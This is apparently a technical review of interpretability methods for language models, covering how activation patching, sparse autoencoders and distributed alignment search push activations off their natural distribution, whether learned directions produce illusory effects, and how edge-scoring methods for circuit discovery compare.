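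Grant and colleagues measured how far three methods shift activations from those the model normally produces. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between a model's average activations in two conditions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned units, and this reconstruction replaces the original. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of an activation to swap between two runs. They tested mean-difference patching and SAEs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and DAS on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters.

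They compared natural and altered states using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the states in one set would have to move to reproduce the other set. Because even two samples of natural states differ somewhat, they also measured the distance between the natural sample and the natural states that each intervention was meant to imitate, and subtracted it as a baseline.

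All three methods moved the states further from the natural sample than this baseline, even where the interventions produced the intended behaviour with high accuracy. Grant and colleagues also used other measures, including the distance to the nearest natural state and to a flat surface fitted to the nearest neighbours. Any such result depends somewhat on the measure. For mean-difference patching, the layer with the smallest earth mover's distance was not necessarily the layer where the states looked closest in a plot.

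In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), Luo, Feng and colleagues measured how far SAE reconstructions are from real activations using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the distance was 1.99, while two samples of real activations were 0.22 apart. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the distances were 6.91 and 2.60.

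Some interventions keep the model's states much closer to natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering, patching and noising in Gemma 3 kept the altered states at a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and changed their length by at most 10 per cent. The similarity is only limited evidence that the altered states were natural, because natural states at the same positions mostly had similarities of at least 0.997 to one another. The paper's control is more convincing. Interventions at other token positions moved the states about as far but did not have the same effect on the output, so the effect can't be a general result of leaving the natural distribution.

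### Changes that later layers ignore

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't undermine the claim the experiment is meant to support. In the simplest case, the divergence doesn't change the next layer's output. Suppose that layer takes h₁ and h₂ as inputs and outputs h₁ − h₂ and 2h₁ − 2h₂. Adding the same number to h₁ and h₂, however large, changes neither output, so the rest of the network receives exactly the same values.

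A divergence can also be harmless along a direction that the network uses, if only the rough value matters. Grant and colleagues trained a small network to sort artificial states into ten classes. One coordinate was near −1 or 1, the other was near 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and each of the ten combinations was a class. Within each class, the two coordinates were positively correlated. Swapping one coordinate between two states breaks this correlation and creates points that don't occur in the natural data. If those points still fall within the boundaries of the right class, the network gives the right answer for the same reason it does on natural states.

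### Changes that activate unused pathways

A pernicious divergence does undermine the claim. One way it can do so is by activating a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues constructed a network in which this happens. A state has four coordinates, and the next layer has three units, each of which outputs 0 whenever its sum is negative:

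- unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network answers A if the units add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this vector to a B state to turn it into an A.

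| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch appears completely successful because it changes the answer to A both times, but the first patched state produces that answer only through unit 3, which no natural state activates.

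Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched state to the nearest point between natural A states. Here this removes the effect, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused it. The check is less decisive than they suggest, because a point halfway between two natural states can itself be unnatural. The nearest point here is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, and it gives 0 on all three units. The second patched state moves to the same point and also loses its effect, even though it had used unit 1 just as a natural A state does.

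A divergence can also change behaviour that the experiment doesn't test. To show this, Grant and colleagues added a third answer, C, and a context value v that comes from elsewhere in the network. The scores become

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3, B = 0.25, C = unit 3 + v − 1.

For the first patched state, A and B both score 0.25, and the network breaks the tie in favour of A. C scores v − 0.5. If the researcher tests only contexts where v is 0, the patch appears to work. At v = 0.9, C scores 0.4 and the network outputs C, although no natural state would produce C at that value. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Testing every context to rule it out is infeasible, so they recommend testing an intervention in varied contexts and reporting how far it moves the states.

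### The verdict depends on the claim

In their conference slides, Grant and colleagues distinguish the claim that researchers have found *a* pathway that does something from the claim that they have found *the* pathway that does it. The patch in the constructed network supports the claim that adding the difference vector can make the network answer A, but not the stronger claim that the network normally recognises A this way. The weaker claim may be enough for someone who wants to control a model, but explaining the model requires the stronger one.

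A change to the activations can matter even if the next layer cancels it. If the layer computes h₁ − h₂, adding 1 to both leaves the result unchanged but changes each term, so it would mislead a researcher studying what each term contributes. But the same change would be the right test of whether the layer ignores that direction. Grant and colleagues conclude that no one can list every harmless divergence without considering the claims being tested.

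Divergence also differs from spoofing, because a state copied from another prompt can be entirely natural and still give later layers false information about the current prompt.

### Training interventions to stay close

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss when they train DAS. Suppose an intervention is meant to leave one variable at value u and another at value w. They collect natural states from prompts where the variables really have those values, and average them to get a target h\*. If ĥ is the state after the intervention, the loss is

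L = ½‖ĥ − h\*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h\*).

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The full training loss is the usual DAS loss, which rewards the intended output, plus L multiplied by a weight ε.

In a test on the 7-billion-parameter model with a task about prices, the earth mover's distance fell for small values of ε, while the interventions kept their accuracy and possibly gained a little. So, at least in this case, much of the divergence wasn't necessary for the intervention to work.

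They then applied a version of the loss to the ten-class network, without the usual loss, and restricted it to the directions that DAS identifies as causal. The distance along the two meaningful coordinates fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.7 per cent with the usual loss and 99.9 per cent with the new one. The new loss also helped when they learned the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training explained 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy. This suggests that reducing divergence is useful in practice, though the data were artificial and had only two meaningful coordinates.

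The loss doesn't guarantee that an intervention uses the natural mechanism. It reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and a small remaining divergence may be enough to activate a hidden pathway. The target can also be poor. In the constructed network, the average of the A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network classifies as B. The method also needs natural prompts with the right combination of values. These were scarce in the price task's dataset, so the team had to generate them.

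### Following the shape of natural states

Averages are especially unrepresentative of natural states when those states lie on a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and found that its states for the seven possible answers formed a loop. They then moved the state from one day to another in small steps, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted to the loop.

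The model's answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line, which cuts across the loop. The team measured how unnatural the outputs were by adding up their distance from the model's ordinary output distributions along each path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the total was on average 2.8 times lower along the curve.

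The team also chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for internal states that would produce it. The states they found followed the fitted curve much more closely than a straight line did. This is good evidence that the curve matters to the computation, but to fit it, the researchers had to know in advance which concept they were looking for and its value for each prompt.

Luo and colleagues' method doesn't require that knowledge. They trained a diffusion model, a kind often used to generate images, on a billion activations. After an intervention, they add noise to the altered state and let the diffusion model remove it, which moves the state closer to typical ones. In Llama models with 8 billion parameters, this made steered text more fluent at the same strength of steering. But the diffusion model handles one token's state at a time and has no information about the prompt, so it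 can make a state typical in general without making it fit the surrounding text.

### Does distance reveal the wrong mechanism?

All these methods make altered states more typical, which would be enough if the pernicious divergences were just the large ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested that assumption by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models (1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the test set, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off after an intervention to see whether a successful result had depended on them.

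Liu and Chen first tested whether distance from natural states could identify the interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Scores below 0.5 mean that these interventions were usually closer to natural states than those that succeeded through the natural mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the model's decision through a hidden pathway, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger one.

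This result is a problem for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, the models that score answers during training. It flags a patched activation as divergent if its distance from natural activations exceeds a threshold, and labels the divergence pernicious if the patch also changes the output by at least 10 per cent of the original difference. That rule would miss a hidden pathway that a small change activates. It would also label a divergence pernicious whenever a large change to a genuine mechanism had a large effect.

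Liu and Chen instead record the range of each neuron's activation in later layers on natural prompts with the same answer, then repeat the intervention while keeping these neurons within their ranges. If the decision weakens, it depended on unusual activity. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, the case it is designed to detect. When each neuron stayed within its range but the combination was unusual, scores in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A version that also checks combinations did better in most cases, but scored only 0.48 on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

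The experiments with added pathways show that an intervention can succeed through the wrong mechanism, but they don't measure how often this happens in unmodified models. In those models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. The exception was a variant of DAS that Liu and Chen barred from using the most prominent directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of its successes on subject–verb agreement relied heavily on such neurons. The low figure for standard interventions is reassuring only about hidden pathways that push individual neurons outside their ranges. In the models with added pathways, the same check caught at least 80 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes of this kind, but at most 2.6 per cent when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

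DAS seems particularly likely to find hidden pathways because it searches for whatever produces the intended answer. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with pathways of the visible kind, at least 81 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. In GPT-2 small, adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all successes to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. Penalising unusual downstream activity therefore looks more promising than penalising distance at the point of intervention, but Liu and Chen tried it only on that model.

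### What unnatural states can reveal

Researchers would also lose information if they avoided unnatural states altogether. If two components always change together, researchers can only tell which of them the model uses by creating a combination that never occurs naturally. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out what researchers miss when they patch one component at a time.

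Suppose component A has value a and feeds component B, whose value b is always a copy of a. Both values are 0 on the clean prompt. One hypothesis is that the output equals b, and another is that it equals b + a(b − a). If a researcher sets A to 2, B also becomes 2, and both hypotheses predict an output of 2. If the researcher sets only B to 2, A stays at 0, and both again predict 2. No experiment on a single component can distinguish the two hypotheses. The researcher can distinguish them by setting A to 2 while holding B at 0, because the first hypothesis then predicts 0 and the second predicts −4.

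Real networks are less clear-cut. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and patching one component at a time could always distinguish, at least slightly, between any two of the hypotheses they considered. But in 171 runs, patching both components made the interaction they were looking for more than ten times as visible, in mean square. An interaction found this way may still play no part in the model's ordinary answers, so the experiment is more useful for choosing between hypotheses about the mechanism than for measuring how much a component normally matters.

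They also ran the test on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They changed an S-inhibition head and measured whether a given change to a name mover's output still had the same effect on the answer. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size. For this connection, the name mover's score from ordinary patching was still a good estimate of its effect after the earlier head changed.

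## Learned directions that change the output more than the whole state does

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of a state to copy, and copying that part often changes the output more than copying the whole state does. The whole state contains the part, so the source of the extra effect is not obvious.

### How DAS learns what to patch

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesis written as a small program with named variables. It then looks for the part of the network's state that holds one of these variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method because a variable does not have to correspond to any particular set of neurons.

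One of their examples is a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose we conjecture that h₁ stores the first input. We run the network on (0, 1) and overwrite h₁ with its value from (1, 1), so both inputs should now count as 1 and the answer should become "true". But the sum rises only to 1.54, and the answer stays "false". The conjecture fails because the network rotates its inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the hidden state back, its two coordinates equal the two inputs, and swapping the first coordinate gives the predicted answer.

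DAS finds such a rotation by gradient descent. Let h be the state on the clean input, h′ the state on the counterfactual input, and Δ = h′ − h. For a single direction d of length 1, the patched state is

h + (d · Δ) d.

This patch copies the counterfactual value along d and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. Training updates only d and keeps the model's weights fixed. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which falls as the patched model gives more probability to the answer the hypothesis predicts.

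Researchers usually score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects are either both matched or both mismatched. DAS scored 100 per cent on the hypothesis that the network first checks each pair separately, while the best alignment found by searching over groups of neurons scored 60 per cent.

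DAS can also learn more than one direction. The researcher normally chooses how many, but Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number too. A large subspace doesn't guarantee success. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic in two versions of a model. The learned subspaces covered about half of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, yet accuracy on new problems was only 1.6 and 12.5 per cent.

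Given enough dimensions to search, distributed alignment search (DAS) can find a direction that changes the output as predicted even in a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance. DAS could not raise the accuracy of the swaps in small networks, but it could in networks with very large hidden layers.

### Scores above 100 per cent

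Tigges and colleagues (2024) trained a single direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4B and patched it at every position of a layer. On a scale where 100 per cent means the logit difference of the counterfactual run, it scored 109.8 per cent. Copying the whole layer scores exactly 100, because everything after that layer then runs as it would on the counterfactual prompt. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts, the median DAS score is two to three times the score for copying the whole state, according to Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*

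A higher score could mean that DAS has isolated the concept from information that interferes with it. It could also mean that the patch produces an effect that the network does not produce on its own.

### A dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a small network in which a patch creates its own pathway. The network takes a number x, stores it in three hidden units as (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Unit 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 can affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 on every input. Unit 3 carries x to the output.

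Suppose the clean input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 5.

| Part copied from the counterfactual run | Hidden state after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The mix is the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. Unit 1 differs between the two inputs, and the patch spreads this difference over units 1 and 2, which sets unit 2 to a value it never takes without the patch. The output is the same as after patching the real pathway, even though the patch leaves unit 3 unchanged.

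Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the later name movers a signal that includes whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues made counterfactual prompts by swapping the order of the two names, so a patch that transfers the position should make the model answer with the wrong name. They trained one DAS direction on the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and another on the residual stream just after that layer, both at the last token.

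The effect of each patch is the drop it causes in the logit difference between the correct name and the wrong one, as a percentage of the original difference. At 100 per cent, the model gives both names the same logit, and above that it prefers the wrong one.

| Patched part | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
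| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly raised the logit difference, so this layer does not normally pass the position on. But patching only the learned direction removed almost half of the logit difference.

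The third row is the team's main check for the illusion. An MLP's 3,072 neurons affect the rest of GPT-2 small only through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space have no effect on the rest of the model. If the learned direction follows a real pathway, removing the part of it that lies in those dimensions should make no difference, but doing so eliminated most of the effect. For the residual stream, the team treated dimensions that have no effect on the three name movers' attention queries as disconnected, and removing the part of the direction in those dimensions changed little.

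They also found that, across prompts, the disconnected part of the MLP direction separated the two name orders much more clearly than the part that reaches the output. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction in the MLP with a stronger effect than the original one.

It could also be that the MLP contains two real signals about name order that cancel, and that the learned direction picks out one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because exact cancellation should be rare and partly because of the result with random weights. They argue that such a direction should exist in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, whether or not the MLP takes part in the task.

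This would help explain why ROME can edit facts in layers where causal tracing shows little effect. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, interventions on a single direction closely approximated ROME's edits. Without the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score was below 0.001 for every edit. So a successful edit can also work through a dormant pathway.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, object to the check, the evidence and the word "illusion".

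They first apply the check to the real pathway in the small network, the direction (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the real pathway loses 80 per cent of its effect and seems to fail the check.

This happens only because the remaining vector is shorter than 1. Makelov's team rescales it to length 1, which removes the loss: the hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues had expected rescaling to make the loss even larger. But after rescaling, the mix of units 1 and 2 also passes the check. The output depends on only one combination of the hidden units, so removing the disconnected part turns both directions into a multiple of (0, 2, 1). We therefore can't tell from the small network whether the check works. The check is more informative in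 GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs.

They are right more broadly that a direction may faithfully represent a variable and still have a large disconnected part. Inputs change a layer's activations in many directions, which can include dimensions that later layers ignore. Finding a large disconnected part is therefore not enough to show an illusion.

They also point out that the small network has more than one correct description. In rotated coordinates, it computes x as x − x + x, and the supposedly illusory mix is one of the positive copies. No experiment on the network's inputs and outputs could show that unit 3 is the real pathway and the mix is not. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network. In GPT-2, however, a similar change of coordinates would have to combine the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and they think the boundaries between these components are meaningful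 because attention heads and MLPs have different functions.

Wu and colleagues regard the experimental evidence as weak. They argue that an accuracy of 4.2 per cent means DAS failed to find anything in the MLP, and that the logit difference can fall by a large fraction even when the model's output barely changes. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half. That is correct, but the average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7 per cent is roughly 1.6 logits, which is substantial for one direction in a layer that normally contributes nothing helpful.

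Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov's team also trained DAS directions on facts in GPT-2 XL, one for each pair of facts, and tested each direction on the pair it was trained on. This training can produce a direction that simply makes the model give the other answer, and that direction may not work for any other fact.

If better experiments confirmed such effects, Wu and colleagues would treat them as evidence of "latent causal structure". The network contains weights that turn the patched state into the new answer, and a method for studying networks should be able to find them. The effects would show that the network has this pathway, but not that it uses the pathway on ordinary prompts.

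The two teams disagree less about GPT-2 itself. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, DAS reached about 70 per cent accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 but 4 per cent in the MLP. Both teams conclude that the residual stream carries the name order there and that the MLP contributes little.

### When a part exceeds the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz ask how much of a learned direction's effect researchers can also produce by copying the whole state. Answering this doesn't require settling what counts as an illusion. Whole-state patching is a good reference because it involves no training and transfers exactly what the network computed at that location.

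To see how a part can exceed the whole, suppose that the output changes in a straight line as the state changes, the same first-order approximation that attribution patching uses. Let w be the gradient of the output metric with respect to the state. Copying the whole state changes the metric by w · Δ. Copying only the part along d changes it by

e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ).

If we split the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole state. So one direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the effects of the other directions sum to a negative number. For example, suppose the output is w·x, where x is the state and w = (2, −1). If the state changes by Δ = (1, 1), the first coordinate changes the output by 2 and the second by −1, so the whole state changes it by only 1.

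| Patched part | Effect |
|---|---|
| Whole state | 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1 |
| First axis | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Second axis | (−1) × 1 = −1 |
| Best single direction | ½(1 + √10) ≈ 2.08 |
| Direction perpendicular to the best | ½(1 − √10) ≈ −1.08 |

The best direction lies halfway between the directions of w and Δ. If θ is the angle between them and is less than 90 degrees, the largest possible effect is

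½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. Here θ is about 72 degrees. It happens to be the same in Makelov's small network, where the best direction would change the output by more than twice as much as the real pathway does.

The excess can have different causes. In the example above, the input actually changes both coordinates, and the second change lowers the metric. If the two axes represent separate features, the first feature contributes 2 and the second cancels part of it, much as counterweights oppose other components.

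When w = (1, 1) and Δ = (1, 0), the second coordinate does not change with the input, and the whole state has an effect of 1. The best direction has an effect of 1.21 because it also moves the state by 0.35 along the second coordinate. Nothing in the network opposes the first feature, so the patch itself creates the excess. With w = (0, 1) and the same Δ, the whole state has no effect, but the best direction still has an effect of 0.5. This is the simplest form of Makelov's illusion, in which the first coordinate is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant.

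The same learned direction is used for many pairs of prompts, which can prevent it from changing the output more than the whole state does. If one pair requires a change along the first axis and another requires an equal change along the second, no single direction can have an average effect more than half that of the whole state.

### What the loss rewards

The training objective determines which of the network's possible effects DAS selects. Tanyel and Ayvaz call an objective effect-seeking if it keeps rewarding larger effects. Cross-entropy is effect-seeking until the predicted answer's probability gets close to 1. For example, if the model gives its answer a probability of 0.8 on the counterfactual prompt, cross-entropy still rewards a patch for raising the probability above 0.8, even though the unpatched model doesn't exceed 0.8 on either prompt.

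A target-aimed objective is lowest when the patch's effect has a chosen size. One example is the squared difference between the patch's effect and the total effect of replacing the whole input. Other methods choose a direction without using the effect, for example by taking the difference between the average states for two classes of input.

The team tested the theory on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started with the last layer's output at the last token, where whole-state patching reproduces the total effect exactly because only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits come afterwards. Some single direction could exceed the total effect in 1,124 combinations of model and task, and DAS with cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,096 of them. The median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model.

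When the team changed only the loss, replacing it with the squared difference, training from the same starting directions produced effects that differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0 per cent. This is strong evidence that the loss causes the excess at this location. The angle formula also worked well on tasks where every pair contrasts the same two answers. In the thirteen models that do not cap their logits, it used the angle measured before any training to predict the largest achievable effect, with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6 per cent. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives an effect 3.3 times that of the whole state.

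The theory also explains an exception, a version of the IOI task with twenty names, where the best single direction had less than the total effect in every model. When DAS could use at least 16 directions, their effect again exceeded the total effect in every case.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether a second feature was lowering the whole-state effect. CausalGym's number-agreement prompts often change the noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". They made new pairs that changed only the number, and DAS still had a larger effect than the whole state in all 84 cases. The excess also remained on prompts that weren't used to learn the direction, because a direction can overshoot in the same way on those prompts.

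### Excess effects in earlier layers

In earlier layers, the effect of whole-state patching has to be measured at each location. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS at 18,221 locations in six models with up to 1 billion parameters, where each location is one layer and one region of the sentence. At 16,489 of them, patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state.

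Patching a single location could understate its role if the output depends on information from two places together. The team therefore patched each location jointly with one other region in the same layer, and used the extra effect whenever it was larger than the effect of patching the location alone. At 4,300 locations, even this more generous measure showed no significant positive effect, but DAS changed the output significantly more. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times the total effect.

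Many of the excess effects depend on attention. A learned direction can make later heads attend more to the patched token, even when copying the whole state leaves their attention unchanged. To test this, the team kept all later attention weights at their clean-run values. Summed over all locations, this removed 58 per cent of the excess but only 10 per cent of the whole-state effect.

Training DAS to match the whole-state effect at each location brought the learned effects close to that target. This confirms that the objective controls the size of the effect, but not that the new directions represent the right variable, because many directions can have an effect of the same size.

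A direction can have a larger effect than the whole state even without training. Outside the IOI task, patching along the difference of average states gave 0.88 times the summed whole-state effect, and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times, but patching along the direction halfway between the two gave 2.11 times. Training a direction to have a large effect moves it towards directions that exceed the whole-state effect.

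### Published scores reconsidered

Tanyel and Ayvaz also re-examined the CausalGym results and found that the released code swaps the clean and counterfactual token positions, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. On the other ten tasks, DAS scored above whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600 cases. They then corrected the code and retrained DAS on the affected tasks at five model sizes, and it again scored above whole-state patching every time.

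DAS led the benchmark because it produced larger effects at each location, not because it chose better ones. To separate these explanations, the team measured the whole-state effect at the region where DAS scored highest in each layer. The amount by which DAS exceeded the whole-state effect at these regions accounted for essentially all of the gap in the benchmark scores.

The sentiment result is less certain. When the team repeated the experiment in Pythia-1.4B, the direction scored 114.7 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 85.0 to 137.4. The true value behind the published 109.8 per cent may therefore not exceed 100 per cent.

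A learned direction can have a larger effect than whole-state patching without having higher accuracy. If whole-state patching already flips every answer, a stronger patch can't raise accuracy. DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 locations, and its accuracy was also significantly higher at 8,800 of them. At most of the rest, the two did not differ significantly in accuracy.

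### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, alone or together with one other region, and give its uncertainty.
2. Report the learned effect as a ratio to this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the location.
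3. If the learned effect is above zero but the reference is not, do not conclude that the network uses the location.

They also advise repeating the patch with attention held fixed. The whole procedure takes at most five patched forward passes per pair of prompts. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", with effects given as multiples of the total effect.

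| Location | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Learned effect lost with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 88% |
| Last layer, last token | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

The whole-state effect is larger for "sweet" at layer 8 than for "cherished" at layer 10, but a map of the learned effects alone would make "cherished" look more important.

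The check measures the size of an effect, so it cannot establish whether a direction represents the intended variable. Patching along Makelov's residual-stream direction lowers the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for patching the whole state. But good independent evidence supports this direction. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. Patching along that second direction, which the team computed without DAS, lowers the logit difference by 111.5 per cent. The learned direction may therefore be roughly right, and its measured effect may still overstate how strongly the network uses it.

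### Where the first-order argument fails

The straight-line approximation is much less accurate in earlier layers than at the last one. It ranked locations by their excess only moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.62. At 4,894 locations, at least one DAS run exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly by changing attention, which responds nonlinearly to the patched state. The approximation also failed in Gemma-2-9B, which limits the size of its final logits. The largest effect there was reliably above the predicted maximum in 47 of 71 tasks, and in none after the team removed the limit.

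The rule that effects add up applies only to perpendicular parts of a state, so it does not cover sparse autoencoders, whose latents generally overlap, or methods that use non-linear alignment maps. The three-step check still works for these methods because it compares measured effects and does not rely on the approximation.

Whole-state patching is an imperfect reference in earlier layers because copying only some of a layer's states can have a larger effect than replacing the whole input. In Pythia-410M, patching the adjective and verb of a review at layer 14 produced 120.3 per cent of the total effect. The reference can also be too low if the network has to combine information from three or more regions.

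It also can't settle the dispute about cancelling signals. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that such signals do not explain the effects at locations where whole-state patching does nothing, because only the net effect reaches the output. They are right about the location's overall contribution. But if two real features there have effects of 2 and −2, the net effect is zero even though the network uses both, and a learned direction that isolates one of them would fail the third step. To distinguish this from a dormant pathway, a researcher has to check whether ordinary inputs change each feature and whether later components respond to it.

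## How far importance scores change with the data and the settings

Two researchers who study the same task in the same model will sample different prompts, and may choose different replacement values and ways of estimating importance. The circuits they find can then differ considerably, for example because they used too few prompts or because the model has more than one mechanism for the task.

### Three ways to score an edge

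Most of the evidence comes from methods that score edges, the connections between components. To avoid patching every edge separately, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the first-order gradient estimate to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP):

EAP(u → v) = (z(x′) − z(x)) · ∇m(x).

Here z is the output of the earlier component u, and ∇m(x) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of the later component v on the clean prompt. The edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit.

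EAP recovered hand-built circuits better than ACDC did on average across three tasks, but its scores were poor estimates of the true patching effects. In a small model that completes Python docstrings, the scores explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects and overstated the effects by about a factor of two.

So as not to miss edges where the metric is flat at the clean prompt, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, average the gradient over K points between the two prompts, a method they call EAP-IG, for integrated gradients:

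EAP-IG(u → v) = (z(x′) − z(x)) · (1/K) Σ ∇m(xₖ), where xₖ = x + (k/K)(x′ − x) and k runs from 0 to K − 1.

The points xₖ are blends of the two prompts' token vectors. With K = 1, the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues found that K = 5 was enough.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with the true patching effects, and EAP scores correlated less strongly on every task. But EAP-IG's average error was not consistently smaller, and it ranked the full set of edges less accurately than EAP. Its advantage was mostly in the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, apparently because EAP underrated the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP.

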